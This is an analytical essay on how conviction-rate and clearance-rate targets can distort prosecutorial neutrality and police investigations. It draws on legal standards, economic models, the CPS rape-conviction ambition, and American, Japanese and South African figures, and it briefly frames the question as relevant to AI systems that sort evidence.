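# Conviction rates, clearance targets and prosecutorial neutrality, and what they imply for AI investigators

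## The duty to be neutral and the figures prosecutors are judged by

A public prosecutor is the lawyer who brings criminal cases on behalf of the state. Most legal systems give prosecutors a duty of prosecutorial neutrality, which requires them to seek and weigh facts both for and against a suspect and to put a just outcome ahead of a conviction. Yet voters, superiors and budget offices often judge prosecutors and police by convictions won and crimes solved. People have long asked how far such figures distort the search for truth in these offices. The same question now applies to AI investigators, meaning AI systems that search, sort or interpret evidence for police or prosecutors, because whoever builds or buys one has to decide what counts as good performance.

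### From police file to verdict

In an ordinary American case, the police record a crime, look for a suspect and make an arrest before a prosecutor opens the file. According to Open Oregon's textbook chapter *Courtroom Players*, the prosecutor's work then includes meeting the arresting officers, interviewing witnesses, visiting the crime scene, reviewing the physical evidence, recommending bail or release, conducting the trial and recommending a sentence. Most convictions come through plea bargains, in which the defendant pleads guilty without a trial in return for a lesser charge or sentence.

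Prosecutors have considerable discretion over whether to charge. Federal prosecutors follow the US Department of Justice's Justice Manual, whose 2018 text on charging appears in DAC-IPAD's *Excerpts from the Department of Justice Justice Manual*, a compilation by a committee that advises the US military on sexual assault cases. Once they have probable cause, the standard that also governs arrest warrants, prosecutors can ask for more investigation, prosecute, refer the case to another jurisdiction, divert the suspect to a programme outside the criminal courts, or drop the matter. To prosecute, they must also believe that the admissible evidence will probably be enough to obtain and sustain a conviction. The same compilation reproduces the stricter 2017 standards of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main professional body of US lawyers, which require evidence sufficient for conviction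 beyond reasonable doubt and a charge that serves the interests of justice.

Who directs the investigation before that point depends on the country. In England and Wales, and for most crimes in the United States, the police decide which leads to follow, and the prosecutor sees what they found. American prosecutors also run some investigations themselves, typically into fraud, corruption or organised crime. In Germany the public prosecutor's office is legally in charge of the investigation from the start, though police officers do most of the work in routine cases. Section 160 of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires the office to investigate exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. In France an investigating judge directs the investigation in the most serious cases. The United Nations' *Guidelines on the Role of Prosecutors* (1990) allow for all of these arrangements, because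 they give prosecutors a role in investigations only where local law or practice does.

American prosecutors represent one side of a contest but are also expected to be impartial, an odd position that history partly explains. As the R Street Institute's *Lawfare or Justice?* (2026) recounts, English law for centuries left prosecution largely to victims and their neighbours. Medieval jurors were expected to investigate and to arrive in court knowing the facts. When juries became passive listeners, finding and contesting evidence fell to the two opposing sides. The American colonies inherited this adversarial system before they had regular public prosecutors. Other countries built their procedure more around a shared inquiry.

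Participants in a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *What's Changing in Prosecution?* (2001) noted that most civil-law countries, those whose law rests chiefly on comprehensive codes, divide among several functions the powers a US prosecutor holds alone. They also noted that most of these countries require prosecution whenever there is enough evidence. Prosecutors under that rule have less freedom to improve their statistics by choosing which cases to bring. The division of labour with the police also matters, because where detectives lead the investigation, a target for prosecutors affects the search for evidence only indirectly, through what prosecutors ask detectives to do. A target for the police affects that search directly.

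### The duty in the primary texts

The ABA sets out the duty of neutrality in Standard 3-1.2(b) of its standards for prosecutors, which makes it their primary duty "to seek justice within the bounds of the law, not merely to convict". *Guidelines for Prosecutors that Defense Attorneys Love*, by the Californian defence firm Greg Hill & Associates, quotes this wording. Under the same standard, prosecutors should protect the innocent as well as convict the guilty, and respect legal rights, including those of suspects and defendants. The United Nations guidelines, adopted in Havana in 1990, are more concrete about evidence. Prosecutors must attend to every relevant fact, whether it helps or harms the suspect (guideline 13(b)), and must not start or continue a prosecution when an impartial investigation shows the charge to be unfounded (guideline 14).

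The standards of the International Association of Prosecutors, which the Hong Kong Department of Justice reprints in an appendix, go further than the UN text. Under them, prosecutors should seek to ensure that all necessary and reasonable enquiries are made, whether the result points to guilt or innocence. This is more demanding than considering what is already in the file, because it includes looking for what is missing. Under an older American rule, Ethical Consideration 7-13, as quoted by City Ethics, a prosecutor should not intentionally avoid pursuing evidence merely because it may damage the prosecution's case or help the accused. A prosecutor who deliberately leaves an alibi unchecked would break that rule, but one who never thinks of checking it would not clearly break it.

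The duty is thus well established in principle, but its limits are unclear. The official comment to Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.8* describes the prosecutor as a "minister of justice" but concedes that how far this obligation goes is debated and varies between jurisdictions. *Theories of Prosecution*, an article in the California Law Review, repeats the complaint that the legal profession has left most day-to-day prosecutorial decisions unregulated and relied on a general call to seek justice. *Against Adversary Prosecution* (2018) traces the difficulty to the contest itself, in which prosecutors and the public treat a conviction as a win and an acquittal as a loss, so the prosecutor is expected to make the strategic choices that a private lawyer would make for a client. Prosecutors get little guidance from the duty and much more from the figures they are judged by, so the figures are likely to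 have more influence on them.

The Justice Manual bars federal prosecutors from considering how a charging decision might affect their own professional or personal circumstances, and it gives no weight to the time and money already spent on an investigation. The accompanying comment, in the DAC-IPAD compilation, says these factors are listed for clarity, not because anyone expects government attorneys to yield to them. The comment expresses confidence in prosecutors more than it provides a safeguard. The UN guidelines come closer to addressing the incentive by asking that promotion rest on objective factors, in particular qualifications, ability, integrity and experience, but they don't exclude conviction rates, which are arguably objective too.

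### The figures in use

Two rates recur throughout the debate, one for prosecutors and one for the police:

Conviction rate = convictions ÷ cases prosecuted to a result

Clearance rate = recorded crimes that police count as solved ÷ all recorded crimes

Police usually count a crime as solved because they have arrested or charged someone, though counting rules differ between countries. Conviction and clearance rates are both outcome measures, which record what happened in the end. A process measure records how the work was done, such as whether a detective checked an alibi or whether the prosecution handed over a laboratory report on time. Some process measures have no bearing on neutrality. For example, Mesa County, Colorado, lists a shorter time to plea among the goals in its *District Attorney 2024 Budget*. Time to plea measures speed, but not whether anyone looked for exculpatory evidence,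 which tends to clear a suspect or weaken the case.

Local governments have long used outcome measures for prosecutors, including several besides the conviction rate. Marc Levin collected examples in an undated column for the Texas Public Policy Foundation, written in 2006 or later because it cites a report from that year. San Bernardino County, California, had two performance measures for its district attorney (the elected chief prosecutor of a county or district). One was the share of felony (more serious) cases that ended in a prison sentence, with a goal of 33 per cent. Johnson County, Kansas, used the total prison and jail time that its prosecutors obtained. Fort Bend County, Texas, counted felony and misdemeanour dispositions, meaning cases concluded by any route, and Dallas County counted both filings and dispositions.

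Levin objected that volume may only reflect more crime, and he preferred measures such as restitution obtained and victims' satisfaction. These have merits, but they are still outcome measures, and neither would show whether the right person had been convicted.

His examples are old and second-hand, but more recent documents from prosecutors' offices confirm the practice. The Orange County District Attorney's *2009 Update to 2008 Business Plan* (2009) named the felony conviction rate as the Californian office's key performance measure, with a goal of 90 per cent of filed adult felony cases. The office's *2013 Business Plan Performance Measures Update* (2013) kept both the measure and the goal. In June 2026 San Luis Obispo County (2026) published a felony conviction rate of 82.4 per cent for the fiscal year 2024–25, against 74.5 per cent statewide, though this was a favourable comparison rather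 than a target. These documents show that offices present conviction rates as success, but none contains evidence on whether a figure altered any investigation.

Offices differ in what they count as a case and what they count as a conviction. San Luis Obispo's rate includes plea agreements, the Paso Robles Daily News (2026) reported. Contra Costa County, also in California, advertised a rate of 96 per cent for 2025, which according to Claycord (2026), a local news site, meant guilty verdicts in 25 of 26 felony jury trials. Contra Costa compared this with a statewide average of 81 per cent rather than 74.5, presumably because the 81 per cent figure also covered only trials. Yuba County's *FY 2017-2018 Proposed Budget* (2017) reported convictions in 88 per cent of the 675 felony cases closed in 2016. Of those convictions, 69 per cent were for a felony that had been charged, so about 61 per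 cent of closed cases ended in such a conviction. In Travis County, Texas, the district attorney campaigned for re-election on a rise in the conviction rate for violent crimes from 38 to 91 per cent. Crime and Justice News' *DA’s Conviction-Rate Claims Investigated in Travis County, Texas* reports that journalists found the formula behind the claim questionable.

There is still a reasonable case for counting convictions. Orange County's stated reason was that the rate reflects the quality of filing decisions, preparation and trial performance. An office that loses many cases may be charging people on thin evidence, which harms them whatever the verdict. A prosecutor who follows the ABA's test, and files only where the evidence supports conviction beyond reasonable doubt, should win most cases. A scrupulous office would therefore be expected to have a high conviction rate, but so would an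 office that never looks for evidence that might weaken its cases.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described this problem in general terms in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, discussed attempts to steer the British economy through the money supply in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). He observed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell took some of his examples from police statistics in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decision-making, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The two laws are often treated as one, but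 Campbell's is stronger because it says that the work being measured may get worse, as well as the measure becoming uninformative. Both laws are generalisations from experience that describe tendencies, and neither indicates how large the effect will be in a given prosecutor's office.

### Choosing cases and searching for evidence

For prosecutors, the difference between a measure that distorts the figures and one that distorts the work depends on two separate effects. A measure can change which cases an office brings, drops or settles (case selection), or it can change how police and prosecutors look for evidence within a case. Only the second effect is one-sided investigation, which means looking harder for evidence of guilt than for exculpatory evidence, or stopping once there is a suspect.

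An office can raise its conviction rate just by dropping weak cases. Suppose it receives 80 strong cases, of which it would win 95 per cent, and 20 weak ones, of which it would win 40 per cent. If it prosecutes them all, it obtains 76 and 8 convictions, a rate of 84 per cent. If it drops the weak ones, the rate rises to 95 per cent, although nobody has interviewed a witness differently or left a lead unexamined. Some of the dropped defendants may have been innocent, in which case dropping the charges is in keeping with the UN guidelines and the ABA standards. Others may have been guilty of crimes that are hard to prove, and dropping those cases harms the victims. Selection can therefore be a serious failing even when the search for evidence was neutral. The ABA was addressing this kind of avoidance when it allowed prosecutors to file charges even where local juries tend to acquit for the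 offence in question.

The older ethical rule, Ethical Consideration 7-13, as given in the University of Houston Law Center's *Duty of the Lawyer to a Client*, calls for restraint in selecting cases because the prosecutor represents the sovereign. It covers the prosecutor's responsibilities towards evidence and witnesses separately.

*Prosecutor plea bargaining and conviction rate structure* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants, some of them law students, played prosecutors in groups of three to five. The law student with the highest conviction rate in a group earned a $25 bonus and the runner-up $15; undergraduates played for smaller sums. The experimenters varied whether guilty pleas counted towards the rate. When pleas counted, participants made more plea offers, and the trial penalty, the extra punishment for those who refuse a deal and lose, grew larger. This is reasonably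 direct evidence that the definition of a rate changes how people dispose of cases. The experiment does not show how it affects the search for facts, because a computer gave participants weak, medium or strong evidence of guilt and they only decided what to do with it.

Published rates have the same limitation. A conviction rate that rises while the number of charges falls suggests that prosecutors are being more selective, but neither figure shows whether anyone checked an alibi. Finding that out requires reading the case file. It is also hard to predict whether a target will make prosecutors more or less willing to check. Before charging, a prosecutor who fears an acquittal has a good reason to test the alibi, because a weak case can still be dropped without hurting the conviction rate. Once the charge is filed and the case counts in a rate like Orange County's, finding that the alibi holds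 means losing a conviction.

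## What a conviction rate measures and how it can be raised

A prosecutor can raise their conviction rate by dropping weak cases or by putting more work into winning the rest. *Convictions versus Conviction Rates* (Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer, 2008; published in the *American Law and Economics Review* in 2009) presents an economic model of this choice and tests parts of it on American data. The paper opens with a candidate for county prosecutor who claimed a personal conviction rate of 98 per cent, and points out that someone who spent a whole year on a single case could easily reach 100. Its evidence comes from human prosecutors' offices and concerns the choice of cases, so it bears only indirectly on one-sided investigation.

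### A prosecutor with a fixed budget

The model starts from a large pool of possible cases, all for the same crime. They differ in strength, θ (theta), which runs from 0 to 1. Each case the prosecutor brings costs a fixed amount, C, plus whatever effort, e, goes into it. The chance of winning is:

Chance of conviction = θ × P(e)

P rises with effort, e, but by less and less, and it never reaches 1. The prosecutor chooses how weak a case to accept and how much effort to spend on each accepted case. The number of convictions is the sum of θ × P(e) over all the cases brought, and the conviction rate is that sum divided by the number of cases brought.

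The first version of the model has a prosecutor who wants only the greatest total value of punishment for the money, whom the authors call a social planner. If θ × V(e) is the value of the expected penalty in a case, two conditions describe the best use of the budget:

θ × V′(e) = λ, for every case brought

θ × V(e) ÷ (e + C) = λ, for the weakest case brought

Here V′(e) is the gain from a little more effort, and λ (lambda) is the value of one more dollar of budget. In words, the last dollar should achieve as much in each existing case as it would in opening a new one. When the budget grows, this prosecutor brings more cases and works harder on each. The conviction rate can rise or fall, because the extra effort raises it and the extra, weaker cases lower it. A falling rate may therefore mean only that the office can now afford to bring weaker cases.

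The second version, the political model, adds the pressures of office. The prosecutor now values the conviction rate with weight α, personal goals with weight (1 − α)β, and convictions themselves with weight (1 − α)(1 − β). Personal goals include an easier life, higher pay for staff and a later career. The model includes the rate because voters don't know how many cases an office could have brought, so a percentage seems more meaningful to them than a count of convictions.

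As α rises, the prosecutor puts more effort into each case and makes more generous plea offers, since a conviction counts for more than the length of the sentence. The main result is that a prosecutor under this pressure may push the conviction rate above the level a social planner would choose, bring fewer cases and so impose less punishment in total. The paper quotes a former examiner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, who wrote after the Madoff fraud that enforcement staff liked to bring only cases they would win and turned others away as too small or too complicated.

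In their model, Rasmusen and colleagues assume that the prosecutor has no evidence of innocence to conceal from the court, and in their formula more effort always makes a conviction more likely. Checking an alibi that turns out to be true would make a conviction less likely, so the model leaves out the kind of work that the duty of neutrality requires.

### The same rate by different routes

Suppose an office has 100 cases. The chance of conviction is 95 per cent in 50 of them, 70 per cent in 30 and 40 per cent in 20. If the office prosecutes them all, it can expect 47.5 + 21 + 8 = 76.5 convictions, a rate of 76.5 per cent. It can raise that rate in several ways.

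| What the office does | Cases prosecuted | Expected convictions | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutes everything | 100 | 76.5 | 76.5% |
| Drops the weakest 20 | 80 | 68.5 | 85.6% |
| Keeps only the strongest 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| Prosecutes everything, but leaves exculpatory leads unchecked in the middle 30 | 100 | 81 | 81% |
| Drops 11 of the weakest 20 | 89 | 72.1 | 81% |
| Prosecutes everything, and lenient plea offers bring 17 convictions in the weakest 20 | 100 | 85.5 | 85.5% |

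In the fourth row, the missing evidence raises the chance of conviction in the middle group from 70 to 85 per cent. The 4.5 extra convictions are of people the courts would have acquitted if someone had followed the leads. Dropping 11 weak cases produces the same 81 per cent rate without changing the search for evidence, so someone who sees only the rate cannot tell the two offices apart.

Publishing the number of cases and convictions beside the rate would help show that cases were dropped, because the office that dropped them has about nine fewer convictions. But those counts would not show the unchecked leads. An office that raised the middle group to 85 per cent honestly, by tracing another witness or preparing better for trial, would also report 100 cases and 81 convictions.

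### American districts and Japanese prosecutors

Rasmusen and colleagues studied how real offices behave by combining a 2001 federal survey of all 2,341 state prosecutors' offices with FBI crime figures. They left out the most populous 5 per cent of districts and any whose reported figures implied a conviction rate above 100 per cent or below zero. About 1,400 districts remained in the regressions, and the median conviction rate was 90 per cent.

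Among otherwise similar districts with the same number of prosecutions, a 10 per cent larger budget went with a conviction rate about 1.1 per cent higher, which would raise a rate of 90 per cent to about 91. Ten per cent more prosecutions went with a rate only 0.31 per cent lower, which would reduce 90 per cent to about 89.7. (The working paper prints 87.27, which doesn't follow from its own estimate.) The paper infers that the average district could bring many more cases without much harm to its rate. If this is right, modest changes in case selection affect a typical American rate far less than they do in the example of 100 cases, where the groups differ sharply.

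The authors claim "mild support" for the political model, which seems generous. Appointed prosecutors had lower conviction rates than elected ones, as the model predicts, but only 14 offices in the data had appointed prosecutors. The difference is statistically significant in just one of three versions of the regression, and there it is an implausible 114 percentage points. The model also predicts lower conviction rates where terms of office are longer, since voters then exert less pressure. The estimate shows the opposite, and the authors say they cannot explain it. Larger budgets were associated with more prosecutions, about 2.5 per cent more for each extra 10 per cent of money. The social planner model requires that result, but the political model also allows it.

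Their comparison with Japan is more striking, and they think case selection explains Japan's higher conviction rate better than tougher judges would. In figures from the early 2000s and before, American state prosecutors won 85 per cent of their felony cases and federal prosecutors 90 per cent, while Japanese prosecutors won 99.9 per cent. Among defendants who contested their guilt, Japanese courts still convicted 98.4 per cent in 2004, compared with 83 per cent in US federal courts in 2003. Japan had about 1,200 prosecutors, while the United States had 32,000 for twice the population. Each Japanese prosecutor faced roughly 1,166 solved crimes a year, against 438 arrests for each American one. Japanese prosecutors took 14 per cent of arrested suspects to court, compared with around 42 per cent in the United States.

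The paper calls this comparison crude because the two countries' crime data don't match, and it cites a dissenting view from the economist Gary Saxonhouse.

### The 60 per cent ambition for rape cases in England and Wales

England and Wales are better documented because campaigners took the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) to court and the judges set out its internal papers. The CPS decides whether to charge in serious cases. For every offence, its lawyers must ask whether an objective, impartial and reasonable jury would be more likely than not to convict.

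A 2009 judgment distinguished two ways of answering that question. A prosecutor who takes the "bookmaker's approach" predicts the verdict from what juries have done in similar cases. One who takes the "merits-based approach" imagines being the fact-finder and asks whether the evidence merits a conviction. The law requires the merits-based approach. The difference matters most in rape cases, where some jurors may distrust a complainant who had been drinking or who waited before going to the police. A conviction rate, however, counts the verdicts of real juries, so a prosecutor judged by it does better by predicting how those juries will decide, prejudices included, which the legal test forbids.

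According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *EVAW v DPP* (2021), a senior CPS official introduced a conviction rate of 60 per cent for rape and serious sexual offences in 2015–16. He called it an "ambition" and a benchmark but denied that it was a target, a distinction the judges considered "a fine one". The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, later obtained a 2015 report of a consultation with CPS managers. The report put the rape conviction rate for 2014 at 57.2 per cent and made clear that managers expected these "levels of ambition" to push rates up. The Law Gazette reported that the levels for domestic violence and hate crime were even higher.

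In September 2016 the same official gave CPS leaders a paper on rape trials. The conviction rate in those trials had fallen from 52.4 per cent in 2010–11 to 45 per cent. He told the leaders they could raise it by winning 197 more convictions or by not charging 350 weak cases. If both were ways to reach 60 per cent, the two numbers are consistent only if nearly all of the 350 cases would have ended without a conviction. The leaders agreed on refresher training for specialist prosecutors. The CPS also removed the phrase "merits-based approach" from its guidance, because some prosecutors had taken it to mean that they should charge almost every complaint.

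The End Violence Against Women Coalition, a campaign group, alleged that these steps amounted to a change of policy. By the time of the appeal, it no longer claimed that the CPS had adopted the bookmaker's approach, but said the changes risked leading prosecutors to apply it. In its *Joint Media Briefing* (2021), it added that CPS units knew they were being assessed against the 60 per cent figure. According to an account published by the Victims' Commissioner, who speaks for victims of crime, trainers had told prosecutors they could reach 60 per cent by taking 350 weaker cases out of the system, and within a year the CPS was prosecuting about a thousand fewer rape cases.

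In March 2021 the court dismissed the claim on every ground. The judges found that the legal test had not changed, that the training had not told anyone to use the bookmaker's approach, and that CPS leaders were entitled to worry about falling conviction rates. They did not decide whether the 60 per cent figure had changed any charging decisions. In judicial review, English courts normally accept the public body's account of the facts, and the judges said they could not determine why prosecutions had fallen.

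The CPS has given varying accounts of why it dropped the figure. In 2019 it told the Law Gazette that such levels were "not an appropriate tool" for measuring success in bringing the right cases to court. A spokesperson mentioned fears of a "perverse incentive" to charge fewer suspects, but the service's national lead for rape prosecutions later denied that the CPS had believed this. In its statement on the judgment, the CPS said it stopped using the figure in January 2018, though the Gazette had been told April. It explained that both an acquittal and a decision to stop a weak case can show the system working properly. This last explanation is the most persuasive, because a conviction rate counts every acquittal as a failure.

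The best evidence on the effect comes from inspectors who read case files. *Rape Inspection 2019* (HMCPSI, 2019), a report by the CPS's independent inspectorate, found that prosecutors had misapplied the charging test in 2 per cent of sampled cases, down from 10 per cent in the 2016 inspection. The inspectors rejected the claim that prosecutors were charging only easy cases. They also pointed to a 23 per cent fall in police referrals, which contradicts the Victims' Commissioner's account that referrals were steady. The Law Gazette reported that they found no evidence that conviction rate targets had influenced decisions.

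This counts against the strongest version of the allegation. It doesn't fully rule out a subtler one, that prosecutors became more cautious in borderline cases. Two careful prosecutors can apply the test properly to such a case and reach opposite answers, so a general shift towards caution would be hard to detect by reviewing individual files. Later figures fit such a shift, but they also fit several other explanations. According to The Independent's *Rape victims 'denied justice' as convictions fall to record low*, completed rape prosecutions fell from 3,034 in 2018–19 to 2,102 the next year, while the conviction rate rose to 68.5 per cent. The CPS had abandoned the 60 per cent target by then, so the target cannot be the whole explanation.

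### Screening out weak cases

The English episode also provides the best argument for watching conviction rates. A prosecutor who expects to answer for acquittals has a reason to drop weak charges early, which spares innocent defendants a trial. If the rate falls anyway, managers can tell that something may be wrong. In 2016 CPS leaders saw falling rates, asked prosecutors about them and learned that some felt obliged to charge whenever they could not disprove what a complainant said. Others believed that the evidential test was lower for rape than for other crimes. The inspectors had separately found the test misapplied in a tenth of 98 sampled cases. The Court of Appeal said a falling rate should be taken seriously because prosecutors may be bringing cases that fail the test, and because the fall affects both complainants and suspects.

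Under some conditions, a conviction rate may also make people search harder for exculpatory evidence. Those conditions are part of the wider question of how rewards shape investigations.

South African lawyers and researchers argued about this publicly in 2026. That spring, the new head of the National Prosecuting Authority (NPA), Andy Mothibi, gave Parliament's justice committee conviction rate targets of 87 per cent in the high courts, 78 per cent in the regional courts and 74 per cent for murder. The Daily Maverick, a South African news site, reported that the murder figure was challenged and that Mothibi promised to check it.

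In June, a contributor to the Daily Maverick defended the use of conviction rates. Prosecutors have a constitutional duty not to bring cases without enough evidence, the writer argued, so a high rate may show that they are screening properly. The writer added that taking every reported case to court would undermine fair trials and add to the backlog. Conviction rates for organised crime had stayed above 90 per cent for five years, which the writer took as a sign of competence under pressure. The writer accepted that the NPA should use other indicators as well.

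In reply, the Prosecutions Project, a research initiative at the Dullah Omar Institute, pointed out that the NPA calculates its conviction rates only on cases that reach a verdict. The number of such cases fell from 300,000 in 2004–05 to 170,000 in 2024–25, a drop of 43 per cent. Most cases that prosecutors enrol in court never reach a verdict, because prosecutors withdraw them, judges strike them off or the accused stops turning up after repeated postponements.

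This weakens the defence considerably. Early screening protects an innocent person by keeping the case out of court, but it hasn't protected someone whose case collapses after a year of postponements. A rate based on verdicts leaves out both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Supporting the claim that the NPA screens well would require figures on how many cases prosecutors declined at the start and how many collapsed later. The same defender notes a shift in South Africa towards investigations led by prosecutors. In those investigations, a conviction target can directly affect the search for evidence.

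### Falling rates in Washington

In Washington, DC, a falling conviction rate has caused alarm, but people disagree about what it means. *Trump admin celebrated the prosecution of accused MS-13 ringleaders*, Polantz's August 2026 analysis for CNN, covers the federal trials of the US Attorney's office under Jeanine Pirro. Between January and April the office won convictions in only four of eight jury trials, while federal juries nationwide convict about 90 per cent of the time. Of the nearly a dozen cases it tried next, two ended in acquittal and four in deadlock.

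That comparison probably overstates the gap. CNN's *‘They’ve lost the jury pool’* (April 2026) gives the national figures as about 90 per cent convictions and 10 per cent acquittals, which exclude hung juries, while the Washington tally includes them. If "nearly a dozen" means eleven, the later trials produced five convictions, or 45 per cent of trials but 71 per cent of verdicts. The latter figure is still well below 90 per cent, though it is based on very few cases.

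Some people who work in the courthouse thought jurors distrusted the Trump administration and the Justice Department. Others said jurors were examining the evidence more closely and finding it too weak. The main example in the August analysis is the prosecution of two alleged leaders of the MS-13 gang, in which two successive juries failed to agree. One defence lawyer called it "a failure of proof". Yet experienced prosecutors had brought the case, and they had won convictions of alleged co-conspirators in 2013. The office was also short of staff after firings and departures. If the charges were weak, the conviction rate fell for the reason its defenders say it should. If jurors were instead reacting to national politics, the fall is weak evidence about the quality of the prosecutors' work.

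Rasmusen and colleagues also noted that hostile juries can raise a conviction rate, if the difficulty of persuading them makes prosecutors so selective that they bring only the strongest cases. Washington's prosecutors evidently hadn't become that selective by the summer of 2026. If they do, their conviction rate could recover without any improvement in their investigations.

Pirro rejected the criticism as "hogwash" and objected to judging the office by acquittals and hung juries alone. She had a point, since many defendants plead guilty and a rate based on trials leaves them out. But such a rate also leaves out cases dismissed before trial. Just Security's *Federal Criminal Cases Dismissed in the District of Columbia* (2026) lists federal prosecutions there that ended in dismissal between the start of 2025 and 20 July 2026, and records whether a grand jury, which must approve serious federal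 charges, had reportedly refused to do so. In one case, prosecutors charged a defendant with unlawful possession of a firearm on 21 August 2025 and the case ended a week later, so a trial conviction rate would not include it.

### Caseloads and dismissals

Dismissals also depend on how busy an office is. In Westword's *Colorado criminal cases dismissed at higher rate when prosecutors face heavier workloads*, a professor of prosecutorial policy describes a study conducted with Don Stemen. The study covered about half a million cases, all the felonies and misdemeanours that 19 of Colorado's 23 judicial districts resolved between 2021 and 2024. About 45 per cent ended without a conviction, through dismissal, diversion or a deferred judgment, in which the defendant avoids a formal conviction by meeting set conditions.

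The researchers then looked at weekly changes. A district's active caseload typically moved by about 6 per cent, and could be as much as 15 per cent above or below its average. In busier weeks prosecutors settled fewer cases through plea bargains, and more were dismissed instead. Comparing weeks is more convincing than comparing districts, because the local law, juries and elected prosecutor seldom change from one week to the next. Chance variation in the evidence is also unlikely to follow the caseload so closely. Westword's account gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

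The effect of this on a conviction rate depends on which cases the office counts. If it counts every case it closes, as Yuba County did, a heavy caseload lowers the rate even though the prosecutors are no less skilled. If it counts only verdicts, as the NPA does, it leaves out dismissed cases and the rate may not change. Staff shortages make the problem worse, and some Colorado offices have more than half of their attorney posts vacant. Quotas for the number of cases each prosecutor must close would add further pressure.

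The proposed remedy is close to the argument for screening. Prosecutors who decline weak cases early reduce their workload more efficiently than those who dismiss them later, and they spare defendants and victims a long wait. Doing this well would probably also raise an office's conviction rate, and in this case the rise would reflect a real improvement.

A conviction rate can also fall because of a reform that makes the process fairer to defendants. In 2019 New York State passed a law that set stricter rules for prosecutors on disclosing evidence to the defence. According to the same article, misdemeanour dismissals for missed trial deadlines in New York City rose from 9 to 48 per cent within five years. Many of those cases were dismissed because prosecutors' offices could not keep up with the work, and some guilty people will have been let go. But any conviction rate that included those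 cases would have shown only worse performance, even though the law had given defendants a better chance to see evidence that might clear them.

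## Clearance targets in police investigations

A conviction rate covers only cases in which the police have already handed over a suspect. Police forces are accountable for an earlier figure, the clearance rate, and a target for it can directly affect the search for evidence. The Marshall Project's *As Murders Spiked, Police Solved About Half in 2020* (2022) describes clearance as the main measure by which American police forces have long judged their success at solving crime. A low rate puts police chiefs under political pressure, but it can also bring calls for more staff and money, which somewhat weakens the incentive to raise it.

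### How a crime comes to count as solved

American police forces report clearances to the FBI under common rules. Under the FBI's 2020 wording, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Definition of 'Clearance' in Crime Statistics*, they can clear a crime by arrest once they have arrested at least one person, charged that person and turned them over to the court for prosecution. The rule doesn't require a conviction, so a later acquittal doesn't change the figure.

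The FBI counts the crimes cleared rather than the people arrested, so one arrest can clear several burglaries. The *2025.0 NIBRS User Manual* (2025), the guide to the FBI's current reporting system, gives an example in which police arrest a man for drink-driving and find that he is wanted for a robbery four months earlier, and the drink-driving arrest clears the robbery.

Police can also clear a crime "by exceptional means", without arresting anyone. According to the IJIS Institute's *Exceptional Clearance Data Element in NIBRS* (2025), they must have definitely identified at least one offender, have probable cause to arrest, charge and prosecute that person, and know exactly where the person is. Something outside their control must also prevent the arrest. The offender may have died or be in another jurisdiction's custody, the victim may refuse to cooperate, or the prosecutor may decline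 the case. Minor offences by juveniles also qualify if police notify the parents instead of taking the child into custody.

Under NIEM's *ucr:IncidentExceptionalClearanceCodeSimpleType*, part of a data standard for government agencies, police can count a declined case as solved only if the prosecutor declined it for some reason other than a lack of probable cause. Prosecutors usually want more than probable cause before they charge, so police can still count a crime as solved when a prosecutor declines the case because a jury would probably acquit.

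The FBI's *More About Clearances* notes that some of the clearances an agency records in a given year may be for offences from earlier years. To calculate the clearance rate, police divide all of that year's clearances by only the crimes recorded that year.

Suppose a city's detectives always clear half of the year's murders by the end of December, and also clear some older ones.

| Year | Murders | Cleared from this year | Cleared from earlier years | Clearance rate |
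|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 50 | 10 | 60% |
| Second | 50 | 25 | 10 | 70% |
| Third | 50 | 25 | 20 | 90% |

The clearance rate rises by 30 points to 90 per cent, although detectives are no more likely to solve a murder in the year it happens. The fall in murders accounts for the first 10 points and the extra old cases solved for the other 20. Solving old murders is valuable, but the 90 per cent rate is far higher than the chance that police will solve a new murder this year.

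The clearance rate can exceed 100 per cent when numbers are small. In *Clearing Up Clearance Rates*, an explainer from the Philadelphia district attorney's office, Tran imagines a town with one homicide in 2020. Its police make arrests that year for that killing and an older one, so the rate is 200 per cent. Tran prefers an "arrest rate", the share of a given year's killings for which police have made an arrest at any time since. Very recent killings make that figure look too low, so the office leaves out those less than three months old.

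A clearance rate can also fall while police are solving more cases. The Marshall Project reported that police solved 1,200 more murders in 2020 than in 2019, a rise of 14 per cent. But murders rose by 30 per cent, so the national clearance rate fell to a historic low of about one in two.

### How a target can bend an inquiry

A detective with a monthly clearance target might have 40 hours to spend. Ten shopliftings in which a guard has already caught someone might take four hours each, while one burglary by a stranger might take all 40. If every clearance counts the same, the shopliftings add ten times as much toward the target, so the detective works on them first. This is called case selection, and the burglary victim is harmed most by it.

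If the detective does take on the burglary, the reward comes when someone is arrested and charged. The detective needs probable cause against one person, and the evidence against the first plausible suspect may be enough. Psychological experiments have found that people tend to settle on an early suspect even without a target, and a target adds a reason to stop looking.

Now a neighbour mentions that the suspect was at work that night. Checking with the employer would take an afternoon. If the alibi fails, the detective gains nothing, because the case already counts as cleared. If it holds, the burglary is unsolved again, and the detective may have to correct the clearance figures. If nobody checks, the prosecutor will find a suspect and the evidence against him in the file, and may never learn of the possible alibi.

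Prosecutors can reduce this pressure by refusing to charge when a file contains little evidence, since under the FBI's rule an arrest without a charge doesn't clear the crime. But they can judge only what detectives have put in the file, and police can sometimes reclassify a declined case as an exceptional clearance.

Some historical evidence suggests that American police once cleared murders too easily. Philadelphia's homicide clearance rate was 96 per cent in 1959. Tran links such high rates to racist policing that led to numerous wrongful convictions, particularly of Black men, but cites a document only for the rate itself. NCJA's *New analysis says murder clearance drop largely an illusion* summarises research by Cook and Mancik, who found that the murder clearance rate fell sharply between 1970 and 2000 while the number of people convicted per victim rose sharply. Many of the earlier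 clearances evidently led to no conviction. However, the data come from only 19 states, and tougher courts could explain part of the rise in convictions.

### England's "offences brought to justice"

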